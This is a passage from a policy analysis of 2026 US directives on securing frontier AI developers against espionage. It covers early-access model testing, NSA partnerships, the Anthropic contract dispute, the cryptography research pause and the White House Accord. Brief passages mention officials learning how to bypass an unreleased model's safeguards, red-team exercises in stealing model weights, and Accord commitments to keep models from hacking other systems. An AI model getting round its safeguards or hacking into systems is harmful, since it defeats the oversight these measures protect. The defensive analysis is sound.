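| July 2 | Give priority to defending federal computer systems | Defense Department, CISA and the Committee on National Security Systems | Order 14409 |
| July 2 | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury Department | Order 14409 |
| August 1 | Set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury Department, NSA and CISA | Order 14409 |
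| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Not stated | NSPM-11 |
| September 3 | Set rules for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget office | NSPM-11 |
| October 3 | Develop security partnerships with willing companies | Defense and Energy departments, ODNI and NSA | NSPM-11 |
| October 3 | Write baseline AI security practices for the security agencies | Defense Department, ODNI and NSA | NSPM-11 |
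| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | NSA and ODNI | NSPM-11 |

### Order 14409 and the theft of intellectual property

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes it US policy "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The tasks it then sets out concern software flaws, early access to models and the prosecution of hackers, so they address theft from developers only indirectly.

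The clearinghouse is a response to AI models that can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Several companies may scan the same program at once and report the same flaw, while nobody scans another program that hospitals depend on. The Treasury Department's group has to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

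A developer benefits from this like any other company that uses the software. But a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that hackers might target federal systems that hold so much threat data and sensitive information about models. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

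Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a foreign hacker who used an AI agent to enter a developer's network, but not Linwei Ding, because Google had authorized him to read the files and he copied them with ordinary software. The order cites laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud by number, but not the laws on trade secrets and economic espionage that prosecutors used against Ding.

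### Early access to the most capable models

The early-access framework applies to "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to qualify, using classified tests of its hacking abilities. Biden's 2023 order instead set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. Testing is a better way to find dangerous models, since a small model can be good at hacking. But a developer could work out from its training plan whether a model would cross Biden's threshold, whereas under the new order it may have to ask the government.

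A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The aim is to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before hackers get similar tools. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both described the 30 days as a period before public release, but according to the text, the period ends when the partners get the model. If the partners have it for several weeks before the public does, the government's access starts earlier than those reports suggest.

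The order attaches conditions to this access that are meant to protect the developer from leaks by the government. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. How much they matter depends on what "access" means, which the order does not define. Officials might send questions to a model on the developer's own servers, and the weights would never leave the company. Or the developer might put a copy on a classified network, which could be necessary if the tests use secret data. That network may be better guarded than the company's, but spies would then have a second copy to try to steal and a second group of insiders to recruit.

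Even an official without access to the weights could learn what an unreleased model can do, when it is due out and how to get around its safeguards. The insider-risk condition could lead an agency to limit the number of testers, log their queries and stop them from saving large numbers of answers. The order leaves these details to the agencies and developers that design the framework. Because the order creates no right that a company can enforce in court, a developer would be wise to get the protections written into a separate agreement.

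Unlike Biden's order, this one does not call for developers to report how they protect their model weights. A company could give the NSA early access to a model and still keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. It could also decline to take part, since agencies may not use this section of the order to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the framework would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

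### From 90 days to 30

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day, telling reporters that parts of it could get in the way of America's lead over China. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the order and that OpenAI had supported it. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and that a voluntary framework might become mandatory. According to another account, Trump called off the ceremony because the chief executives he wanted there could not come. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign and wanted stricter oversight.

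The signed order is almost identical to the leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The one major change cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The conditions on that access, the voluntary framework and the bar on licensing were already in the draft. The draft asked for models "up to 90 days" before release, not "at least" 90 days as SiliconANGLE reported, so companies could have offered less time under either version.

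Trump approved the order on the evening of June 1 after deciding that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The shorter period gives government testers less time to find dangerous abilities, but it may slightly improve protection against spies because officials have access to an unreleased model for fewer weeks.

### Help for willing developers

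Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 is the most direct instruction on protecting developers in the public text of any presidential directive since 2021. In it, the White House gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, ODNI and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to secure the country's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center.

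The 2025 Action Plan made a similar promise without a deadline. Section 4(c) sets a deadline and involves an NSA unit whose job already includes working with developers. But the requirement to "develop partnerships" is loose, and agencies might satisfy it with a single agreement. The memorandum lists six kinds of help after the words "may include", so agencies do not have to provide any particular one.

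Sharing threat intelligence comes first on the list. If the NSA saw a foreign service preparing to attack a cloud provider, it could tell the developers that rent servers there what to look for. The most useful details are often classified, and companies need clearances to receive them. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that started the clearance process in June 2026 would probably have had to rely on unclassified warnings long after the October deadline.

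Agencies and companies could also run joint "AI red-team exercises". This phrase might only mean testing a model for dangerous abilities, which agencies were already doing. In an exercise aimed at espionage, NSA staff could instead play a foreign service that has stolen an employee's laptop, and see whether they could reach the model's weights before the company's security team noticed. They could also copy text from confidential documents a little at a time, as Ding did, to see whether this set off an alarm.

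Help with personnel vetting is the most sensitive item. Agencies might teach companies how to spot false work histories, or they might check applicants' names against government records. A company cannot do the records check alone, and it could reveal a link to a foreign intelligence service that an ordinary background check would miss. However, with some exceptions, the Privacy Act bars agencies from disclosing records about citizens and permanent residents without their consent. Federal law also forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin, and American developers employ many people from abroad. An engineer might lose a job because of a mistaken match in a file that neither the engineer nor the employer could see.

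Vetting at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, received the Chinese job offer in 2022. Agencies would have had to help Google keep checking its existing staff, which is more intrusive.

Another form of help is joint research on security "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". National laboratories could use methods known to intelligence agencies but not to companies to test whether a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a chip could extract weights from it. Such research would take years to improve hardware, but every developer that used the improved hardware would benefit, including those with no dealings with the government.

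Under NSPM-11, the government also offers to improve the physical security and cybersecurity of "our Nation's data centers", a phrase broad enough to include cloud companies that rent machines to developers. Companies can accept or refuse this help wherever they build, whereas Biden's 2025 order on data centers made security a condition of leasing federal land.

The last item is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military. The NSA already offers defense contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. NSPM-11 does not require a developer to hold a defense contract to get similar help. The help would be most valuable to a small company that has training methods worth stealing but cannot afford a large security team.

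Section 4(c) does not name the FBI, and neither did the Action Plan's promise to developers. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI's director, among others, but its public text never mentions the bureau again. Government Executive (2026) listed the FBI among the agencies that are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, but the memorandum's passage on those relationships is about giving national security staff faster access to models. The FBI could still join the security partnerships through ODNI, since part of the bureau belongs to the intelligence community.

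### The comparison with NSM-25

The public texts of the two memoranda differ as follows:

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign spying on American AI | Describes the threat and four techniques | No equivalent passage |
| Intelligence collection | Review priorities to improve detection of threats to American AI, within 90 days | Give priority to foreign AI technology, uses and policies that threaten the United States; no deadline |
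| Supply chain | List critical nodes and how foreign actors could attack them, within 180 days and then ongoing | No list |
| Foreign investment | CFIUS to consider foreign access to AI secrets | No instruction |
| Help for developers | Assistance "as necessary"; unclassified guidance on threats | Partnerships with willing companies, within 120 days |
| Testing | AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests; NSA and Energy Department run classified ones | NSA and ODNI write standard methods; no role for the Commerce Department |
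| Foreign experts | Faster entry, with vetting | Nothing on visas; possible help with vetting companies' staff |
| Progress reports | Yearly reports to the president on all tasks | No general reports |
| Classified annex | Already part of the memorandum | Due within 90 days |

Section 4(e) tells the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize" intelligence collection, which is stronger than Biden's request for recommendations, but it does not replace his review because the target is different. It requires work such as studying a Chinese laboratory's new training method. It does not mention looking for Chinese officers who try to recruit engineers in San Francisco, which is the kind of work Biden's review was meant to cover. The two overlap when the laboratory's new method turns out to have come from an American company.

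Agencies may have kept looking for the recruiters, because the president ranks intelligence priorities in separate documents. If Biden's review raised the rank of threats to American AI, replacing NSM-25 would not automatically have lowered it.

Losing the instruction on foreign investment probably makes little difference, because CFIUS can still consider access to AI secrets without it. Losing the supply-chain task matters more. The duty in NSM-25 to update any list of critical nodes that ODNI may have drawn up ended on June 5. In NSPM-11, Trump promises a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", but the public text does not require any agency to find that chain's weak points.

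Trump may have moved either task into the classified annex, so their absence from the public text does not prove that he dropped them. This explanation is more plausible for the supply-chain list than for the investment instruction, because a government would naturally keep a list of the industry's weakest points secret, whereas Biden had published the investment instruction in full.

The end of the yearly reports also affects enforcement. NSPM-11 requires agencies to send some finished products to the White House, such as the security strategy and test methods, but this requirement does not cover the partnerships with developers.

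### The instruction to end contracts

In contrast to the offer of partnerships, Section 3(b) directs the heads of security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, which means the contractor failed to perform and may owe damages, or for convenience, which requires no fault and usually means the agency pays for work already done.

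The clause resulted from the government's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. Jack Shanahan, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the dispute led to the clause.

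The clause is less clear about what conduct it covers. The policies it refers to instruct agencies, not companies. The most relevant one requires agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that the military depends on, or to disable, weaken or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. On a narrow reading, this forbids only technical means of doing so. Anthropic would then comply, because its limits on use existed only in contracts. The district court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

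A broader reading treats a contractual ban as a way to "prevent use". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) read the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House probably intended this, given the history, but the narrow reading fits the word "capability" better. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the effect would depend on the contracts officials write.

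Two court rulings after the memorandum left the limits unsettled. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its speech, but said agencies could still lawfully end their contracts with the company. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk.

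### Protecting a company the government has dropped

A developer that loses its contracts is still just as attractive to spies. NSPM-11 does not bar agencies from forming a security partnership with such a company, but the loss of contracts could make the partnership harder to run. A company can normally keep its facility clearance only while the government has a reason for it to hold one, usually a classified contract. If the clearance lapsed, the NSA could no longer show the company classified warnings about attacks on its models.

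The drafters seem to have foreseen this problem. Agency heads may grant exceptions to section 3(b) for up to a year, for reasons including "threat intelligence sharing". The agency head must personally report each exception to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days. Agencies can therefore still share threat intelligence, but an official who wants to warn an unpopular company has to persuade the agency head to report that choice to the White House in writing.

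Events before the memorandum suggest that agencies and an AI company can keep cooperating during a dispute. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and the NSA had begun using it, according to news reports cited by the court. However, a preliminary court order was blocking the February measures at the time, so agencies were freer to work with Anthropic than they would have been under those measures.

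The threat may also make other companies less willing to take part. To get useful advice, a developer has to show agencies where its defenses are weak, and some of those agencies can end its contracts. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic cited the company's conduct in private negotiations and its statements to the press. After the appeals court's decision, contractors may be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. They might also become more guarded in private.

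### How supporters and critics read the memorandum

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, includes separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, saw the partnerships and the contract clause as parts of one strategy. The government depends on AI it did not build, so it offers companies contracts, threat intelligence and help against distillation, and keeps contract termination as a last resort. He approved of this approach but thought the memorandum had not settled who decides which uses of AI are acceptable.

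This strategy makes sense for buying AI but works less well for counterintelligence, because warning companies about spies also serves the government's interests. If agencies treat warnings as a reward for cooperative companies, they may fail to warn the developer whose models a foreign service most wants to steal. Horowitz raised a related objection, asking how the United States would benefit from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

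Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was less about Anthropic than about the government's dependence on single suppliers. The administration had already reduced that dependence in May, when, according to the White House, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. These agreements make a threat to end one company's contract more credible, but they also give the government more developers to protect.

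Most other reactions concerned military use and civil liberties. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* explained that Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that later called for AI to become a critical infrastructure sector, welcomed the updated military policies and the effort to recruit technical talent. The privacy group EPIC wrote that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal described a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Faster adoption also creates security risks, since each additional agency that installs a frontier model adds people and machines that a foreign service can target.

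## What agencies and companies did after June 2026

Order 14409 and NSPM-11 set deadlines for agencies between July 2 and October 3, 2026. By early December, officials had announced or described three of the five products that matter most to AI developers, but had given few details about any of them.

| Task | Directive | Due | Delivery status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Order 14409 | July 2 | Reported: White House announced it on July 14 |
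| Classified model tests and early-access framework | Order 14409 | August 1 | Reported: NSA official discussed the program by August 27 |
| Classified annex | NSPM-11 | September 3 | Unknown |
| Baseline AI security practices | NSPM-11 | October 3 | Unknown |
| Partnerships with developers | NSPM-11 | October 3 | Reported: NSA said on December 8 that it was working with them |

### The clearinghouse

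The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. Agencies may still have met the deadline, since Trump had only ordered them to form it by then. The White House (2026) wrote that Gold Eagle used existing government powers and resources and had already begun to receive reports of software flaws and decide which were most urgent.

Officials would not name the companies that had joined, describing the members only as open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) expected Anthropic to take part. It also noted that the administration had not explained which agency would run Gold Eagle's day-to-day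 operations, how the group would work with CISA's existing programs, or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters most for developers, whose own unpatched flaws could be on the group's list.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. The program's status is better described as "reported" than "delivered" because outsiders could not verify from the launch announcement who its members were or how many flaws they had fixed.

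### Early access to models

The testing framework was not yet public in mid-July. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August 27 the NSA was taking a key role in a new voluntary testing program. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

Access to "all" models would go well beyond Order 14409, which offers early access only to models whose hacking ability crosses the NSA's threshold. The agency has a practical reason to want broader access, because it cannot be sure which models cross the threshold until it tests them. But under the order, developers decide whether to ask for that test.

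It is less clear how free developers are to refuse voluntary tests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Trump's order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but the White House had other ways to apply pressure. Egypt Independent reported that, before the framework was due, the White House had imposed an export control ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. These episodes may make developers reluctant to refuse a voluntary test.

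### The annex and the security practices

NSPM-11 promised a classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues" but did not say who would write it. The annex's status is unknown because the White House did not have to announce its completion, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether it was finished on time, late or not at all.

The White House did plan to publish the baseline security practices. The Defense Department, ODNI and the NSA had until October 3 to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, along with guidance that sets the practices. They then had to submit both to four White House officials for review before publication. The memorandum sets no deadline for that review, so the guidance could have remained under review even if the agencies finished on time. Its status is also unknown.

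The strategy's stated aim is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", which could include a developer's unreleased model. But the practices apply to the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. A developer would have to follow them only if an agency wrote them into a contract. They could still be a useful guide for companies, because the memorandum's definition of AI security covers systems "from design through deployment", which includes training.

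### The NSA's statement on foreign spies

The best public evidence of the partnerships came on December 8, more than two months after they were due. In a statement to Axios, the NSA said that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was collaborating with the companies to defend against them. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quoted the statement at length and connected it with a recent scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy.

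The NSA acknowledged that the threat goes beyond hacking and distillation when it included people. The agency might, for example, intercept a message from a foreign officer discussing an engineer in San Francisco, but the FBI would normally handle any follow-up inside the United States, so an arrangement between the NSA and a developer would need a quick way to bring in the FBI.

In the passages quoted by Lotz and The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA did not name a partner or a country, describe any service it provided, or claim that it had stopped a theft. Nor did it say when the work began or whether it was carrying out NSPM-11. The public cannot tell which of the memorandum's optional kinds of help any company has received. The Defense and Energy departments and ODNI had the same task, but the NSA spoke only about its own work, so it is the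 only one of the four agencies whose status is "reported".

The agency also said that its collaboration was "advancing research that improves national security". That suggests the NSA wanted more from developers than better security, and the reports it was answering were about that other interest.

### The pause in cryptography research

Much of the encryption that protects websites and bank transfers depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can work out the primes from the number can read the messages. As AI models became better at mathematics, researchers began using them to look for faster ways to solve these problems.

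Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than they had expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei. The administration then asked them to pause.

Accounts of what followed come mainly from anonymous sources and differ somewhat:

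- The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
- Two people told Reuters that Google had paused too. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).
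- VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

Reuters' sources also described rules the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, developers would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Several news organizations separately reported the request to pause, so the evidence for it is fairly strong. There is less evidence for the rules, which may change or never take effect.

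Espionage was one reason for the request. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' results and use them to break encryption, VandeHei reported. The NSA can reduce that risk by helping a company guard its research, which is the approach in NSPM-11, or by asking it to pause the research. A pause works at once and leaves less to steal, but the company also goes without the results.

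On December 2, the NSA and several technology companies warned publicly that one or more important encryption protocols were weaker than believed. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also restricted their models to make it harder for customers to find such weaknesses.

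Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's involvement and said it was right to decide who sees this research and when. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. VandeHei considered the effort "smart, proactive thinking".

Critics doubted that restrictions would protect anyone. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts similarly argued that controls would harm national security.

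One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic lost less than the two-thirds of its lead that these figures imply, because it paused only one area of research and the 90 days refer to the models' abilities in general. Soghoian's objection is stronger. A Chinese laboratory that finds the same weakness on its own gains as much as one that steals it, and American companies that have stopped looking may learn about it later.

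The NSA answered these reports in its December 8 statement, saying that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that its collaboration let American companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence". But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency may think that a pause in one sensitive field does not slow down technology as a whole, which would make its general denial compatible with the reports.

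### Why developers may hesitate

A developer that wants the NSA's help has to show the agency what needs protecting. NSA experts testing a company's network by posing as foreign spies might find unpublished notes about a weakness in a common encryption method. They would then know which files to protect, but the agency would also have a reason to ask the company to stop that research or share the results. A cautious company might keep its most sensitive projects out of the test, even though a foreign intelligence service would want those projects most.

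NSPM-11 does little to ease this worry, because its public text on partnerships does not limit what agencies may do with information they learn from a company. Order 14409, by contrast, requires confidentiality, nondisclosure and limits on use when developers give the government early access to models. A company could ask for similar terms in its agreement with the NSA, and might want a promise that the officials who help protect its network will not pass on its research.

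This is harder because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it saw new findings first, it could warn the owners of vulnerable systems sooner, but it could also use the findings to read foreign messages before anyone fixed the problem. A company would struggle to tell which purpose a request for delay served, and its customers abroad might wonder too.

A clearance requirement would cause problems for American AI developers because they employ foreign experts, who often cannot get US clearances. The companies would need exemptions or would have to reserve the work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers feared the government might classify their own work and then forbid them to see it. An expert in that position might take a job abroad and take much of the knowledge with them.

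There are still good reasons to use one agency. Officials who understand the research can judge what a spy would look for, and VandeHei wrote that no other federal agency had the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. CAISI does not collect intelligence on foreign spies, though it might seem a less threatening contact because it does not break codes.

The companies were forthcoming at first and told the government about their progress before it asked them to pause. But a developer that makes a similar discovery next year will know what happened to them and may be less willing to come forward.

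### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that the companies promised. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, as well as risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that those controls work, an outside auditor checks them independently, and a board committee oversees the whole system.

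Under these controls, as Mascellino described them, the companies agreed to stop their models from hacking into other systems or accessing them in unintended ways. This would help if an AI agent misused its access, but it would not cover an engineer who copies a training method into a private account. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI addressed theft more explicitly in 2023, when they promised to limit access to unreleased model weights and run insider threat programs.

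The accord could still become useful against spies. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino. Auditors could test for defenses against theft if those standards called for companies to record who accesses the model weights and investigate unusual copying. But a company with weak defenses against insiders could pass its audit if the standards cover only how models behave.

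The auditors will also need protection. A report on where a company's controls fail would help a spy, and every outside team adds people with access to sensitive information.

### A quantum order with a role for the FBI

The administration took a more specific approach to quantum technology, which includes computers that could one day break some of today's encryption. On June 22, 2026, *White House expected to direct intelligence agencies to protect quantum research* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described an order that Trump was about to sign. The Federal Register (2026) published the order, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, three days later.

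Section 7(b) of Trump's order put the FBI director in charge and gave ODNI, the NSA and five departments coordinating roles. The director must propose how many people the bureau needs to expand its Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team. The larger team would coordinate protection against foreign threats and share threat information with government, industry and universities. The director had 60 days, until late August, to report to the president. The order does not require the report to be published, and it is not known whether the director delivered it.

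The public text of NSPM-11 does not set up an equivalent team for AI. The quantum order also requires agencies to coordinate all their outreach about quantum security and threats with the FBI's team, whereas NSPM-11 asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with AI companies only "when practicable". A quantum startup that suspects a recruiter of working for a foreign government therefore has an obvious place to call, while an AI startup might have to choose between the FBI, the NSA and CISA.

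The order required the FBI only to propose staffing, so it does not itself add any agents. The White House could reject the proposal or fail to find the money. Trump also told officials to keep security controls "robust and balanced" and not to unduly hold back quantum innovation.

Under another section, ODNI and the Defense Department are to study how advances in quantum computers affect national security, including the move to new encryption. Their first report is not due until June 2027, about six months after OpenAI and Anthropic announced they had found weaknesses in existing encryption.

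## Staff, money and outside checks behind the directives

In his quantum order, Trump asked the FBI how many people it would need to protect the quantum industry from foreign spies. He did not ask how many people the agencies involved in NSPM-11's partnerships with AI developers would need, and some of them were losing staff.

### The intelligence director's office

ODNI had tasks under both NSM-25 and NSPM-11. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) reports that the office had slightly fewer than 2,000 employees in January 2025 and about 1,500 that August. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced a reorganization that was supposed to shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September, but Defense One calculated that the planned departures would bring the total cut to only about 35 percent. The staff numbered about 1,300 when Gabbard left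 in mid-June 2026, close to that estimate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

The cuts then sped up. On June 19, Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, became acting director. ODNI lost about 200 people between the start of June and late July, when congressional aides said it was little more than half its January 2025 size. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Pulte announced a 30 percent reduction on July 28 but did not disclose how many people the latest round of firings affected. If he was counting from the mid-June figure of 1,300, about 900 people remained. These figures are approximate because the exact numbers are classified.

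About 20 of the people who left came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. They included the senior officer who oversaw analysis of China. A year earlier, Gabbard had merged part of a center for cyber threat intelligence into the council, on the grounds that the council already followed the subject.

Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, has been asking some of the removed staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He took on the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he was also chosen to run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House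 cyber office*). Because he holds all three jobs, he can settle disputes between the offices quickly, but he has less time for each.

Within ODNI, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center must by law coordinate warnings to companies. A 2025 reorganization cut the center's leadership from six senior and assistant directors to one acting director, a former official said in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). The Senate confirmed George Street as permanent director in September 2025 (Jamison, 2025, *George Street Confirmed as New Counterintelligence and Security Director*).

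Under Gabbard's plan, the center was to concentrate on security clearance reform, deterring counterintelligence threats and investigating leaks. Faster clearances could help developers such as Anthropic, which waited 18 months for its facility clearance. But leak investigations need the same staff, and Defense One reported that the center also took on work from an office that had tracked foreign influence on the American public. The center's future was also uncertain. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) proposed moving it to the FBI, while a House bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, would have created a new National Counterintelligence Center.

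### The FBI, CISA, CAISI and the NSA

The evidence on the FBI is thinner. Former officials told Defense One in 2025 that the bureau had moved specialists in foreign election interference and money laundering to other work. Those agents would not have investigated a theft of model weights, and the officials gave no figures for the counterintelligence division. One official, speaking anonymously, said an acquaintance had called the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and been told that the whole office was out patrolling the streets of Washington. The story is secondhand, but an AI startup trying to report a suspicious recruiter would have the same problem if nobody answered.

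CISA has been sending out fewer alerts because of lower "staffing and dollars", according to Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Congress and the White House have fought over CISA's budget, with the White House asking for deeper cuts.

Daniel gave the same explanation for a change at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which now adds context to only some of the software flaws it records. NIST was already losing AI and cybersecurity researchers in mid-2025. Order 14409 again drew on NIST's expertise but relied on existing money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left unclear what resources would support technical work such as designing tests for AI models.

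Outsiders can learn almost nothing about the resources of the NSA's AI Security Center, because the size of the NSA's workforce is classified. The government disclosed a request for $81.9 billion for national intelligence in fiscal 2027, but most of the details are secret, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would give the center two more tasks, running a three-year pilot program to share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers and opening a test-bed where companies and academics could research AI security. The bill would also set up an intelligence community counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

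### What a monthly briefing would take

If the NSA and the FBI agreed to brief six frontier developers every month on foreign attempts to steal from them, they would give 72 briefings a year. If each briefing took ten working days of staff time to prepare, clear for release, deliver and follow up, the work would take 720 days a year. That is a little more than three full-time jobs, which even a much smaller ODNI could fill.

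Producing a briefing takes far more people than delivering it. Someone has to intercept a message or recruit a source, and an analyst has to recognize that an unnamed engineer mentioned in the intelligence works on training methods at a particular company. Cutting analysts who know China can therefore weaken the briefings even if every liaison officer keeps their job.

Each company also needs staff with security clearances to receive the classified parts. A cleared security chief could learn that a foreign intelligence service was targeting a cloud provider, but might not be allowed to tell the uncleared engineers who would have to change the settings. So the agencies would also need to provide an unclassified version.

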